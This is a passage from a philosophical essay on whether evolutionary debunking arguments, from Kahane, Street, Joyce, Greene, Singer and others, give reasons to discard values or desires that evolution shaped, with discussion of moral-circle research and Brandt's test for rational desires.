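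Looking inward can also mislead us. Bramble cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who describes checking whether he is angry about having to wash the dishes and finding no anger, though his wife can see it in his face. Bramble also cites Daniel Haybron's example of a tense person who notices the tension only during a massage. Bramble uses these cases to defend hedonism, by explaining why we might not notice a feeling that all pleasures share. But if people can overlook something so basic about their pleasures, it is risky to rest a theory of value on what they notice. The risk is smaller for agony, which is much harder to miss than mild irritation.

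Even if we know directly that pain is bad and pleasure good, it doesn't follow that nothing else is good or bad. A woman can learn by introspection that an afternoon with her friend is pleasant, but not that the friend matters only for the pleasure. To rule out other values, Sinhababu must also claim that our other ways of forming beliefs about value are unreliable. He supports this by pointing out how much people disagree about morality. Disagreement is a reason for caution, but people disagree far less about whether friendship is worth having than about abortion or capital punishment.

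The exemption also changes the test. The desire for relief from pain began as a means, in the evolutionary sense. A hedonist who keeps it because we can tell that pain is bad no longer judges that desire by its origin. The woman can then ask for her friendship to be judged the same way, by whether she has good reason to value it now.

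## Does knowing that evolution shaped a value give a reason to drop it?

The woman might say that she has good reason to value her friendship, because she can see that it matters. A debunking argument challenges a reply like hers by pointing to a cause that would have made her think so whether or not it was true. If people who cared about their friends left more descendants, she would probably think that friendship mattered even if it didn't.

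Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, describes a similar unease in people who admire someone's looks while remembering why the admiration may have evolved.

### From the cause of a belief to doubt about it

Kahane gives the general form of the argument:

1. Some cause explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That cause is "off track", meaning that it doesn't lead people towards the truth on the matter.
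3. So the person isn't justified in holding the belief.

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of how someone came to believe it. Kahane's example is the suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if they did, Marx gave reasons for his ideas, and a critic has to find fault with those reasons. But someone who chose a belief by flipping a coin can't reasonably keep it once they remember doing so, because the facts did nothing to produce the belief.

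An irrelevant cause doesn't always undermine a belief this much. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but this is no objection to relativity, because he also had evidence for it. A debunker has to show that the irrelevant cause rules out a better basis for the belief.

A juror's hunch shows how discovering such a cause should affect confidence in a belief. Say she gets a hunch that a witness is lying with 90% of liars and 10% of honest witnesses. If she was 50% confident that this witness was lying before she had the hunch, she should now be 90% confident. Then she notices that he looks like a man who once cheated her, and realises that this likeness would have given her the hunch half the time whether he was lying or not. If the likeness alone caused her hunch, she should go back to 50%, but she has no reason to conclude that he is honest.

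If she thinks there is only a 60% chance that the likeness was at work, and otherwise trusts her ear for lies, the figures are:

P(hunch if he is lying) = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66

P(hunch if he is honest) = 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34

She should then be 66% confident that he is lying. Kahane argues more generally that debunking a belief doesn't show it is false, and that if evolution only partly influenced a belief, the belief should lose only part of its support.

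Beliefs about what is good in itself are especially vulnerable to this kind of argument. Marx could point to his reasons, but someone asked why pain is bad may soon have only the intuition that it is. If that intuition doesn't count as evidence, the belief may have no other support.

Even if debunking arguments work, they don't justify an origin filter, because they don't single out the values that began as means. They count at least as strongly against an accidental taste, such as a liking for birdsong, as against a useful one, yet the filter would keep the accidental taste. Kahane points out that if a tendency to value something spread by chance, or as a by-product, the process was even more like flipping a coin.

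### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Street (2006) uses this kind of argument against realism about value. Realism is the view that some things are good or bad independently of all our attitudes, including those we would have after reflection.

She starts from the claim that natural selection greatly influenced what people value. Creatures that saw mortal danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. She thinks selection gave people simpler tendencies, like a chimpanzee's feeling that a threat to its young calls for a response, rather than moral opinions. Those tendencies influence what people believe when they reflect. If people had evolved more like lions, they might think it less terrible for a male to kill another male's young.

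A realist then has to decide whether this influence had anything to do with the truth about value. If it didn't, relying on evolved values would be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck, and most of our beliefs about value would probably be wrong.

A realist could answer that people have thought a great deal about their values since evolution shaped them, and that this thinking can correct the errors evolution introduced. Street replies that we can test a judgment about value only against other judgments about value. If most of the judgments we started with were wrong, we have been testing mistaken judgments against other mistaken ones.

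Suppose instead that evolution did lead people towards the truth. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that just as cheetahs evolved to be fast, humans may have evolved to respond to reasons. Street treats this "tracking account" as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with her rival "adaptive link account". On her account, value judgments were useful because they connected circumstances with helpful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. People who thought they should return favours did return them, and benefited. We can explain why this judgment helped them without assuming it was true.

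The rival account also explains more. People tend to favour their own group over outsiders, which may well have helped their ancestors, but many people now think it wrong. The tracking account can't explain this tendency as the discovery of a truth. It also offers little explanation for why nobody thinks an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it, except that the judgment would be false.

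Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to a tracking account fail. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on the specific evolutionary hypotheses that debunkers have proposed. *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism* finds that we can't yet tell whether our moral beliefs have the kind of history that would debunk them, but suggests that this uncertainty may itself be a reason for doubt. Guzmán's (2026) doctoral dissertation on the dilemma examines when the origin of a belief defeats it.

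Street proposes to avoid scepticism by giving up realism and keeping the values. In her view, things are valuable because creatures value them, but people can still be mistaken about what is valuable. On one version she describes, a person has a reason to do something if they would still think so in reflective equilibrium. People evolved to think that broken bones are bad, and that judgment holds up well against everything else they care about, but a prejudice against outsiders may not.

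Street lets scientists explain our values however the evidence supports, then asks how those values fare when we examine them in light of one another. Friendship can pass this test even if it evolved entirely for mutual aid. This approach is close to the opposite of filtering values by their origin.

### A pill for believing in obligations

Richard Joyce reached a more sceptical conclusion in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). Sinclair, in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, quotes Joyce's best-known illustration, a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Someone who learns that their belief came from such a pill should stop relying on the belief and look for other evidence, even though Napoleon did lose.

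Joyce thinks evolution may have shaped moral beliefs much as a pill might cause beliefs about Napoleon. Scientists can explain why people believe in right and wrong without assuming that anything is right or wrong. He concludes that we have "no grounds one way or the other" for keeping these beliefs (quoted in Slater, 2014, *A Peircean Response to the Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Knowledge*).

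Joyce's target, morality, is narrower than Street's. He takes morality to make demands on people whatever they want. A man who visits his sick brother because he loves him needn't believe in any such demand. Joyce doesn't recommend abandoning moral practice. According to Kahane, he thinks people's other desires may give them practical reasons to keep morality as a useful fiction.

So neither Street nor Joyce argues that people should stop wanting what evolution led them to want.

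### Pushing a man off a footbridge

Other philosophers have tried to debunk some values to support others. Their usual example involves a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people think it is permissible to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most also think it is wrong to save the five by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

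The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene suggested that people object more to killing by pushing someone than by pulling a lever because hitting and pushing are ancient and people evolved a strong aversion to them, while killing by lever is too recent for that. Peter Singer argued that it can't matter morally whether a way of killing is a million years old or two hundred. Both took this as support for utilitarianism, roughly the view that people should do whatever has the best results for everyone, and as an objection to deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have better results.

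In 2001 Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered such dilemmas. Cases like the footbridge produced more activity in areas associated with emotion, and people who approved of the harm took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome a feeling first. In a 2008 experiment, Greene's group gave people a distracting task with digits. The task slowed those who approved of sacrificing one person to save more, but not those who disapproved, and it didn't change how many people approved.

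Later research has weakened some of this evidence. In 2009 Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the 2001 response times and found that the difference depended on a few dilemmas in which hardly anyone approved of the harm. In 2019 Bence Bago and Wim De Neys made people answer quickly while holding a pattern in memory, then let them think again. Most of those who approved of the sacrifice in their final answer had also approved of it in their first, so they hadn't needed to reason their way past a first reaction against it. *Does Neuroscience Undermine Deontological Moral Theory?* also disputes that the brain studies connect emotion with deontological judgments as strongly as Greene supposed.

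The aversion to pushing has held up much better. In a 2022 study of more than 27,000 people in 45 countries, Bago and colleagues found that people in every cultural region they studied considered the sacrifice less acceptable when it took direct physical force. This fits an evolved aversion, though it could also reflect something people everywhere learn as children. Brain scans can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because learned feelings involve the brain as much as innate ones do.

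Greene later relied less on evolution. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (Greene 2013), he compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Gut reactions are quick but inflexible, while explicit reasoning is slow but can adapt to new problems. He therefore thinks people should rely more on reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar. *Neurons and normativity* (Dale 2020) criticises his notion of unfamiliarity.

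The evolutionary story was also probably unnecessary. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, points out that many people already believe that killing with a lever and killing with one's hands are morally alike. They can tell from this alone that something is wrong with their different reactions to the two. Someone who thinks there is a moral difference, perhaps because pushing a man uses his body as a tool, won't be persuaded otherwise by hearing that the aversion to pushing is ancient.

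### Where does the debunking stop?

Greene makes a similar argument about distant strangers. Suppose people are unmoved by the suffering of faraway children only because their ancestors never met anyone from far away. Greene finds it uncomfortable to live in luxury and ignore those children because of an accident of evolution.

Kahane argues that the same reasoning can be used against altruism. Evolution also explains why people care about anyone besides themselves, so an egoist could find it just as uncomfortable to make sacrifices for others because of an accident of evolution. But egoism is open to the same objection. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Torin Alter observe that animals that cared about their own survival left more descendants than animals that didn't, so people would believe they had special reason to look after themselves even if they had none.

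Kahane argues that once debunkers accept that evolution doesn't lead people to the truth about value, they will find it hard to keep their argument from applying to nearly every value. Any exemption needs its own defence. Some hedonists try to exempt pleasure, and Singer exempts concern for everyone's good, which he thinks people reach by reason.

A debunker can reply that evolution has influenced some values much more than others. Kahane accepts that this is likely, since values differ a great deal between cultures. Scarfone (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and the Folk/Theoretical Distinction*, develops the reply by borrowing the natural sciences' distinction between everyday and theoretical judgments. People's everyday sense of how objects move is often wrong, yet physicists have learned a great deal about motion. But physicists can check their theories by experiment, while someone who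 revises an everyday judgment about friendship has to rely on other judgments about what matters, which evolution may also have shaped.

The argument may also apply to debunkers' own standards. Slater notes that Street prefers her adaptive link account partly because it is clearer and simpler than its rival. Preferring clear and simple explanations is itself a value. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) presents a common form of this objection: if Street's dilemma refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief.

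Vavova considers someone who has met only carnivorous tigers and takes this as a reason to think the next one will be carnivorous. Evolution favored this way of reasoning because ancestors who reasoned otherwise tended to get eaten. If this history means that we can't trust our sense of what counts as a reason for belief, we also can't trust our sense that the history is a reason for doubt.

Street could answer that she isn't a sceptic and is only spelling out what realists are committed to. Vavova replies that Street still has to show realists, by standards they can accept, that they have reason to doubt their beliefs, but she has told them to set those standards aside. Vavova's reply seems right about an argument that targets every standard at once. It is weaker against Joyce, who attacks only moral beliefs and can do so using ordinary standards of evidence.

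### Predators, lions and numbers

Anyone who distrusts values because evolution shaped them, but still trusts science, has to explain why evolved senses and reasoning deserve more trust than evolved values. Street answers that we have to mention predators to explain why seeing them was useful, because a creature that missed nearby predators would have been eaten.

Slater uses an imaginary world to show how a belief can be useful without this connection. The world is full of objects that nobody can see or touch. People who believe the objects are large and round happen to get on better with others than people who believe they are small and cubic, and so have more children. After many generations, nearly everyone believes the objects are large and round. They may be right, but the belief would have spread just as widely if they were wrong. Debunkers think moral beliefs are like this.

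Mathematics is harder to place, because numbers aren't physical things we encounter. Joyce thinks it belongs with perception. Suppose three lions are chasing you and you see two of them give up. Slowing down would still be dangerous, and Joyce argues that we can't explain why without assuming that three minus two is one. In 2012 the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane replied that the explanation doesn't need numbers that exist independently of us. It needs only facts about lions, such as that there was one lion, another lion and a third, and that the third is still running. If he is right, anyone who accepts the debunking of independent moral truths should have similar doubts about independent mathematical ones.

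Few people who came to share those doubts would stop counting lions. They might change their minds about what numbers are and keep doing the same arithmetic. Street proposes a similar change of mind about what value is.

### Could survival be good anyway?

Realists have another reply, which doesn't require evolution to have detected values. David Enoch (2010) proposed that a third factor connects our beliefs about value with the truth, much as two clocks can agree because both were set by the same radio signal, even though neither affects the other. According to Vavova, he assumes that survival or reproductive success is "at least somewhat good". Selection led people to value things that helped them survive. If survival is good, many of those things are good too, and many of people's beliefs about value are true.

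In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) defends realism by asking what follows if a claim such as "pain is usually bad" is true or false. If it is true, evolution has led us to many true beliefs, whatever the reason. If it is false, we are badly wrong about value, but realists always admitted that we could be. Skarsaune concludes that the dilemma gives realists nothing new to worry about.

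Street objects that such replies assume what is in question, because evolution would have led us to think survival is good whether or not it is. She compares evolution to a careless hypnotist. Someone hypnotised into a belief about American history can't show that the hypnotist was reliable by pointing out that the belief is true.

Vavova argues that if Street requires us to support our values without relying on any values, she hasn't found a special problem for values. The same standard would rule out trusting perception, because people can check their eyes against their ears but can't check all their senses without using any of them. It would undermine all our other beliefs too, including the theory of evolution.

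The debunker would do better to offer positive evidence that our values are mistaken. Vavova argues that nobody can do this without relying on some values. To show that evolution led us away from the truth, a debunker has to show that useful values differ from correct ones. For example, suspicion of people who look different may once have been useful, but racial discrimination is wrong. But calling discrimination wrong relies on a moral belief. If we put every moral belief aside, morality could be about anything, even throwing ourselves off cliffs, so we couldn't say how likely we were to be wrong about it.

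Vavova's point is a good answer to the claim that evolution makes most of our values probably false, but it doesn't make the third-factor reply very reassuring. Darwin imagined people who had evolved like hive bees, whose mothers thought it their duty to kill their fertile daughters. A philosopher among them could assume that the good of the hive matters most, observe that selection had favoured whatever served the hive, and conclude that evolution had led them to the moral truth. Enoch could say that they would be wrong and we are right, but they could say the same about us.

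Vavova's argument implies that debunking works best when it is narrow. Researchers have sent employers CVs that differed only in the applicant's name, and employers favoured applicants with names common among white people. An employer who learns of this has good reason to distrust a feeling that Emily is better qualified than Lakisha, because the employer already believes that names and race are irrelevant to the job. The employer doesn't need to know whether or how the feeling evolved.

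### What happens to the desire?

All these arguments are about beliefs, whereas an origin filter removes desires. The juror's calculation depended on how likely she was to have her hunch if the witness was lying and how likely if he was honest. That calculation doesn't work for a father's wish that his daughter recover, because a wish isn't true or false. He may also believe that her recovery matters independently of what anyone wants. If Street convinces him that it doesn't, he will have changed his mind about a philosophical question, but he will still want her to recover.

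Parfit discussed a desire that people find harder to defend. Suppose a patient wakes up in hospital and can't remember whether she had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or is due to have one hour of it today. Most people in her place would hope they had already had the ten hours, and would be relieved to hear that they had. Parfit thought it irrational to prefer more pain in the past to less in the future. The preference has an obvious evolutionary explanation, since an animal can still avoid future pain. Kahane thinks this explanation can undermine the patient's belief that her preference is justified, though it can't show that the preference is unjustified. She will probably still be relieved to hear that the surgery is over, even if she gives up that belief.

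Some desires do depend on beliefs about value. A man who dislikes his aunt might visit her only because he believes he has a duty to, regardless of what he wants. If Joyce persuades him that he has no grounds for believing in such duties, he may stop visiting. A debunking argument can thus remove a desire by removing the belief behind it, much as news about penicillin can remove the wish to give it. But a nephew who visits because he is fond of her could accept the same argument and keep visiting.

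The answer is less clear if wanting something involves its seeming good, as some philosophers think. A desire would then be a little like a visual impression, which can be misleading. In one illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after someone has measured them, but the person stops trusting the impression. Similarly, someone might keep a desire but stop acting on it. We can check the lines with a ruler, but to find that a desire misleads us about what is good, we would need some other way to judge what is good, and that would have to rely on things we already value.

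A very general debunking argument gives people no reason to discard their desires. Suppose that realism is correct about every kind of value, and that evolution has left us with no justified beliefs about value. Then, as Kahane points out, we couldn't justifiably believe that we had a reason to do anything, including give up friendship. A person in this position would have no more reason to discard desires because of their origin than to keep them. *The Humanist's Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?* treats what to do with moral beliefs after a successful debunking as a further choice.

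A narrower argument can give someone a reason to resist a desire, because they can still judge it by their other values. Suppose the woman notices that she feels envious whenever her friend succeeds, and learns that such envy probably helped her ancestors compete for status. She may decide to resist it because it makes her unkind to someone she loves. But she could have decided this without knowing anything about her ancestors, and the love that gives her a reason to resist envy also has an evolutionary history.

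## Can reasoning carry values beyond what they evolved to do?

Concern for people one will never meet is harder to explain by evolution than love for a friend, which could have helped our ancestors. Singer (1981) argues in *The Expanding Circle* that people reach this wider concern mainly by reasoning. If he is right, an ability that evolved because it was useful can give people values that evolution never favoured.

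### From a quarrel over nuts to all who can suffer

Singer compares beginning to reason to "stepping onto an escalator that leads upward and out of sight". He uses counting as his model. Baboons reportedly stay away from a thicket if four hunters go in and only three come out, so even a little counting can save an animal's life. People who can count learn to add and subtract, and they discover fractions when a haul of nuts doesn't divide evenly. Eventually they reach irrational numbers, which don't help anyone find food. Natural selection can explain why people can count, but the logic of numbers is also needed to explain where counting led them.

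He thinks ethics developed in a similar way:

1. Early humans already helped their relatives, people who returned favours and, to some extent, the rest of their group.
2. Once they could talk, they asked each other to justify what they did.
3. A justification that the whole group can accept can't favour someone merely for being that person.
4. So, from an ethical point of view, my interests count for no more than the similar interests of anyone else in the group.
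5. By the same reasoning, my society's interests count for no more than those of other societies.
6. The reasoning also covers every being that can suffer, since species is as arbitrary a boundary as race.

Singer illustrates the third step by imagining a woman who says she may take nuts other people have gathered, but nobody may take hers. The others ask what makes the two cases different, and "it benefits me" won't satisfy them. A warrior might do better by saying that good fighters deserve more. He then has to accept that anyone who fights as well should get as much, and that his own share will shrink when he grows weak.

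The warrior's rule is impartial in form but still gives weak people very little, so the fourth step needs more support. In 1981 Singer argued for that step by elimination. If the warrior merely prefers his rule, the group should weigh that preference alongside everyone else's. If he says the rule is true regardless of what anyone prefers, he has to explain what such truths are and how he knows them. Singer thought nobody had managed this, so he concluded that equal consideration of interests was the only rational basis for ethics.

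Singer withdrew this argument in a 2011 afterword. That one person's interests are one set among many is a fact, but the claim that they are no more important than other people's is a value judgment, so the same challenge applies to it. People can also reject equal consideration without favouring themselves. For example, they might hold that nobody may push a stranger off a footbridge, even if doing so would save their own life along with others. By then he had become more open to the idea that people can grasp objective moral truths by reason.

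The fifth step depends on consistency. Someone who agrees that "it benefits my village" doesn't justify an action to the rest of their society can't consistently offer "it benefits my society" as a justification to the rest of the world. But they may never have to justify themselves to the rest of the world. Singer quotes a biblical law that let Israelites keep foreigners, but not one another, as permanent slaves. Israelites could all accept this law, and they didn't need the Canaanites to agree. Singer answers that people who are used to giving impartial reasons will eventually ask why they should be impartial only within their own society. Some people surely do, but they must already want reasons that would hold for anyone, rather than reasons their neighbours will accept.

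Singer stops the expansion of moral concern at beings that can feel. When he imagines himself in the place of a tree, he finds nothing to take into account.

### Where the argument needs sympathy

Someone could follow all six steps and still do nothing for strangers. Singer agrees with the philosopher David Hume that reasoning can't lead to action without some desire. For Singer, that desire is for consistency, since people feel uncomfortable when they notice that their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions. He compares how this desire develops to how people came to enjoy driving. They built cars to get places, then began to go for drives with nowhere to go. Similarly, people first reason impartially to justify themselves to others, then find that they prefer to act on the conclusions. This is much like Mill's account of the love of money.

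A swindler, however, can be consistent without caring about anyone if his private principle is to look after himself and he talks about fairness only to impress people. Singer replies that most people have too much natural sympathy and too many emotional ties to live like this. His argument therefore relies on sympathy twice, since it starts by assuming that people care about their relatives and companions, and later holds that sympathy makes hypocrisy unattractive. Reasoning can show people that strangers' interests matter as much as their own, but it needs sympathy to change what they do.

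Blood donation in Britain shows that many people can see the argument without acting on it. Donors received no money and never learned who got their blood. When the researcher Richard Titmuss asked thousands of them why they first gave, fewer than 2% mentioned anything like self-interest. But 94% of Britons did not give blood, and many of them surely reasoned as well as the donors did.

### Does universal benevolence escape debunking?

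Sidgwick thought that reason requires people to pursue both their own good and everyone's good, but he found no way to decide between the two when they clash (Hauskeller, 2015). De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, use evolution to decide. Selection would have made egoism convincing whether or not it is true. It would not have favoured the belief that everyone's good matters equally, because people who acted on it would have given strangers what they could have given their own children. They conclude that this principle, universal benevolence, survives Street's dilemma and that egoism doesn't.

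If selection didn't favour the belief, something else has to explain why people hold it. Singer proposed in 1981 that the belief comes with the ability to reason, which is too useful for selection to remove. Suppose that reasoning well gives people 10% more surviving children and that helping strangers gives them 1% fewer. Good reasoners who help strangers would still have more surviving children than poor reasoners. But people who reasoned just as well and ignored the conclusion would have even more, and the swindler shows that this is possible. The loss comes from acting on the case for helping strangers, not from understanding it, so selection could have weakened the motive and left the ability alone. Singer's proposal therefore explains why people believe in universal benevolence better than it explains why some of them practise it.

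*Evolution and Impartiality* (Kahane, 2014) mentions the worry that utilitarianism, however unusual its conclusions, builds on moral feelings that probably evolved. Universal benevolence might then be ordinary care for family and friends with its limits removed. If its evolutionary origin makes this care suspect, removing the limits doesn't make it more trustworthy.

His main objection works even if evolution had nothing to do with universal benevolence. Let g₁, g₂ and so on stand for how well each person's life would go under some policy. A utilitarian who accepts universal benevolence chooses the policy with the largest total

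g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ

but the principle doesn't say how to work out any of the g's. That takes further beliefs, such as that suffering is bad, and few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation. If such an explanation discredits the belief that parents may favour their own children, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad. Some ideas of a good life might survive, such as one spent in ascetic contemplation. But Singer would hardly welcome a utilitarianism that promoted contemplation and ignored pain.

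De Lazari-Radek and Singer could say that people can see by reason that suffering is bad, whatever evolution has led them to think. But Kahane points out that parents can also claim to see by reason that they have special duties to their children. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could instead appeal to people's direct experience of pain, as some hedonists do. Kahane answers that even if people know what pain is like, evolution could still explain why they believe it is bad.

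In *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, Andes (2019) argues that benevolence is as open to debunking as self-concern. Crisp (2025), in an article with the same title as de Lazari-Radek and Singer's, finds egoism more vulnerable to debunking than utilitarianism, but takes a more sceptical view that draws partly on disagreement between peers.

If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right that universal benevolence comes from reason rather than evolution, a filter that removes values with an evolutionary origin would keep it but discard the wish that anyone be free of pain. Someone who followed the filter could end up caring equally about everybody without wanting anything for them.

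### Concern that depends on safety

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, suggest that evolution played a larger part in wide concern than Singer allows. They start with water fleas, some species of which grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so it is worth growing only where there is danger.

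Buchanan and Powell propose that people develop a suspicious, group-centred morality in response to signs of infectious disease, scarce resources or hostile outsiders. Where such signs are rare, suspicion mainly deprives people of trade, marriages and alliances, and a more inclusive morality can develop. Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good" because it is likely to be widespread and stable only when life is fairly secure.

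They cite experiments by Joseph Henrich and colleagues in which people from many societies played the ultimatum game with strangers. People from societies with developed markets were much more likely to treat the stranger fairly. They also cite Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill, who found that people favour their own group more where infectious disease is more common. Both findings come from comparing societies that differ in many other ways. Dealing fairly with strangers can also simply be good business, whereas Singer's circle includes people and animals that can never return a favour.

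Buchanan and Powell accept that the standard evolutionary explanations can't account for the most inclusive parts of modern morality. They think safety makes wider moral concern possible but doesn't guarantee it, and that better moral reasoning is one of the other things that help. Their account fits fairly well with Singer's, since people may need to feel safe before they will act on an argument for helping strangers.

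### Has the circle widened?

Some laws have come to cover more people. France once confiscated the property that foreigners left there when they died. According to Singer, the revolutionary National Assembly ended this practice in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. Within a few years the Code Napoléon denied inheritance rights to foreigners unless their own countries gave French citizens the same rights, but France removed this restriction in 1819. Foreigners in England did not get equal inheritance rights until 1870.

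Violence has also declined. *Moral expansiveness around the world* (Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues, 2023) cites Steven Pinker's estimate that violent deaths in Europe fell by a factor of ten to fifty from the Middle Ages to the twentieth century. But people may kill less because they fear the police, so the decline is only indirect evidence that they care about more people.

Researchers can now measure concern more directly. Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, introduced a scale on which people place 30 kinds of people, animals, plants and natural places in an inner circle of moral concern (3 points), an outer circle (2), the fringes (1) or outside (0). Totals range from 0 to 90:

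| Sample | Participants | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimston and colleagues, first study | 117 Americans | 44.2 | 12.3 |
| Crimston and colleagues, second study | 119 Americans | 54.1 | 13.0 |
| Crimston and colleagues, third study | 289 Americans | 44.9 | 13.1 |
| Kirkland and colleagues | 6,665 people from 41 universities | 45.9 | 13.2 |

In the first study, family and friends ranked highest, followed by the participants' own group and then outsiders. Animals that seem more capable of feeling ranked below all these people, and villains ranked last, below plants. So most people extend some concern well beyond their own group, but they don't give everyone the equal weight that Singer recommends.

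In the third study, Crimston and colleagues asked participants to imagine a dictator who would spare a threatened group if one person agreed to die. The groups included people from Africa, prisoners, chimpanzees, ants and coral reefs. Participants said how many members of each group would have to be at risk before they would agree to die. People with higher scores were more willing to die, even after controlling for seventeen other measures, including empathy and religiosity, though the remaining link was small (a standardised coefficient of 0.16). People may not act on such hypothetical answers, but a later study in the same series also linked higher scores to volunteering.

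Kirkland and colleagues found that differences between countries explained only about 4% of the variation in scores. The standard deviation was 13.2, so country averages typically differ from the overall average by about 2.6 points, while people within a country typically differ from its average by about 13. Most participants were young, with an average age under 22, so they may have been more alike across countries than the general population is.

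Scores were lower among people who trusted others less, who thought their society was breaking down, or who saw a larger gap between rich and poor. Scores did not vary with official measures of income inequality. This fits Buchanan and Powell's view that people respond to the dangers they believe in, whether or not the beliefs are accurate. But caring about more kinds of people might also make someone more trusting.

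These researchers questioned each person only once, so their results can't show whether anyone's circle has grown or shrunk. Crimston and colleagues recruited their first two samples from the same website, yet the averages differ by ten points, far more than chance would normally produce. If repeated surveys found a ten-point rise over a decade, it might therefore reflect who took part or how the researchers presented the questions. A better test would follow the same people through an event such as an epidemic or a war.

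Circles of concern can narrow. Jews in Germany had equal legal rights from 1871, but the Nuremberg Laws took away their citizenship in 1935, after years of propaganda presenting them as a danger to the nation. Buchanan and Powell argue that gains in inclusion can erode when harsh conditions return or when enough people believe they have. Leaders who benefit from that belief have a reason to spread it. This is a problem for Singer's comparison with mathematics, because fear doesn't usually make people reject arithmetic they had accepted.

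### A filter that discards its own tools

Reasoning helped people find food and avoid danger, so the wish to reason well probably began as a means in the evolutionary sense. It may also have begun as a means in the deliberate sense, if people first reasoned impartially to defend their conduct. An origin filter that used either sense would discard a person's wish to be consistent. But the filter is attractive largely because of that wish, since carrying the car keys after the chocolate has gone seems confused only to someone who minds being inconsistent.

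A defender could reply that the filter removes desires but not abilities, so people could keep using reason as a tool without valuing it for itself. This is true as long as they still want something that reasoning can help them get. Someone who had discarded friendship, curiosity and the wish to be out of pain would have little use for reasoning.

The defender could also say that people need to use the filter only once, and can discard the wish for consistency last. This is no more contradictory than a list of instructions that ends with "burn this list". But anyone deciding whether to start has to rely on that wish, which the filter would discard. If they can trust the wish despite its origin, they need a further reason not to trust their love for their friends.

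### A new end, or misdirected care for relatives?

Suppose a man sends money every month to feed children in a country he has never visited. He may have come to value their welfare for its own sake by thinking about what they have in common with his own children. Or a tendency that evolved for the care of relatives may be responding to unrelated children, as when a warbler feeds a cuckoo chick.

Buchanan and Powell describe one way such a tendency could have evolved. If early humans lived in very small family groups, nearly everyone they met would have been a relative, so selection could have favoured helping anyone at all. In the standard model, selection discounts a benefit to a relative by r, the degree of relatedness, which is one half for full siblings. If a fraction p of the people someone meets are relatives, helping everyone pays when

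p × r × b > c

where b and c are again the benefit and the cost of helping. Let b be 4 and c be 1, and let the relatives be siblings. If nine in ten of the people met are siblings, the left side is 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.8, so helping everyone pays. If only one in five are, it is 0.4 and helping everyone doesn't pay. Selection would then favour people who were more careful about whom they helped, though some of the older tendency might remain. Buchanan and Powell think it more likely that early humans already lived in larger, competing groups, where helping anyone at all would have been costly from the start.

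The two explanations of the man's donations predict different behaviour. Misdirected care should depend on cues that usually mark relatives, such as growing up together or looking alike, or on features that prompt parental care, such as a small child's face. It should respond little to arguments or to the number of lives at stake. Concern that rests on reasoning should extend to beings that give no such cues, such as fish or people not yet born, grow with the number of lives at stake, and weaken if the person finds a flaw in the argument. Researchers could show some people a photograph of a hungry child, give others Singer's argument from consistency, and compare how many in each group were still donating a year later.

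The evidence so far is less direct. Blood donors never see the patients they help, which is some evidence that people don't need cues to care, though donors can imagine a patient. Participants who said they would die for coral reefs can't have been responding to a resemblance to relatives. But Crimston and colleagues also found that people with wider moral circles tended to be more empathetic, which suggests that feeling plays a part too. Evolved care may provide much of the motive, while reasoning extends it to more people and animals.

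Even if the man's concern is entirely misdirected care for relatives, he isn't mistaken about the children. Like an adoptive parent, he has always known they aren't related to him, and he wants them to eat anyway.

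## Which kinds of history discredit a desire?

The man who feeds distant children has made no mistake about them, but some desires do come from mistakes. If a woman who is afraid of every dog learns that her fear began when one terrier bit her at age three, that seems to be a reason to distrust the fear. Several philosophers have tried to explain what is wrong with histories like hers without condemning every desire that began as a means.

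### Brandt's test

Richard Brandt thought that people come to want what they associate with pleasure. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed a well-known test that applies to intrinsic desires. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, a desire is intrinsic if the person would still have it while ignoring everything its object was likely to lead to. A desire can meet this definition however it began. In *Irrational Desires* (1991), Hubin imagines a woman who has so often enjoyed a cool drink after turning on a tap that she now wants to turn on taps for its own sake, and this desire is as basic as the ordinary desire for a drink.

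Brandt's test for an intrinsic desire is what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at a suitable time. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), the person should be alert and have no doubt that the facts are true, and the facts include whatever the science of the day could tell them. Nobody may praise, blame, reward or punish them, or use prestige to sway them, because Brandt wanted to keep other people's values out. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment and irrational otherwise.

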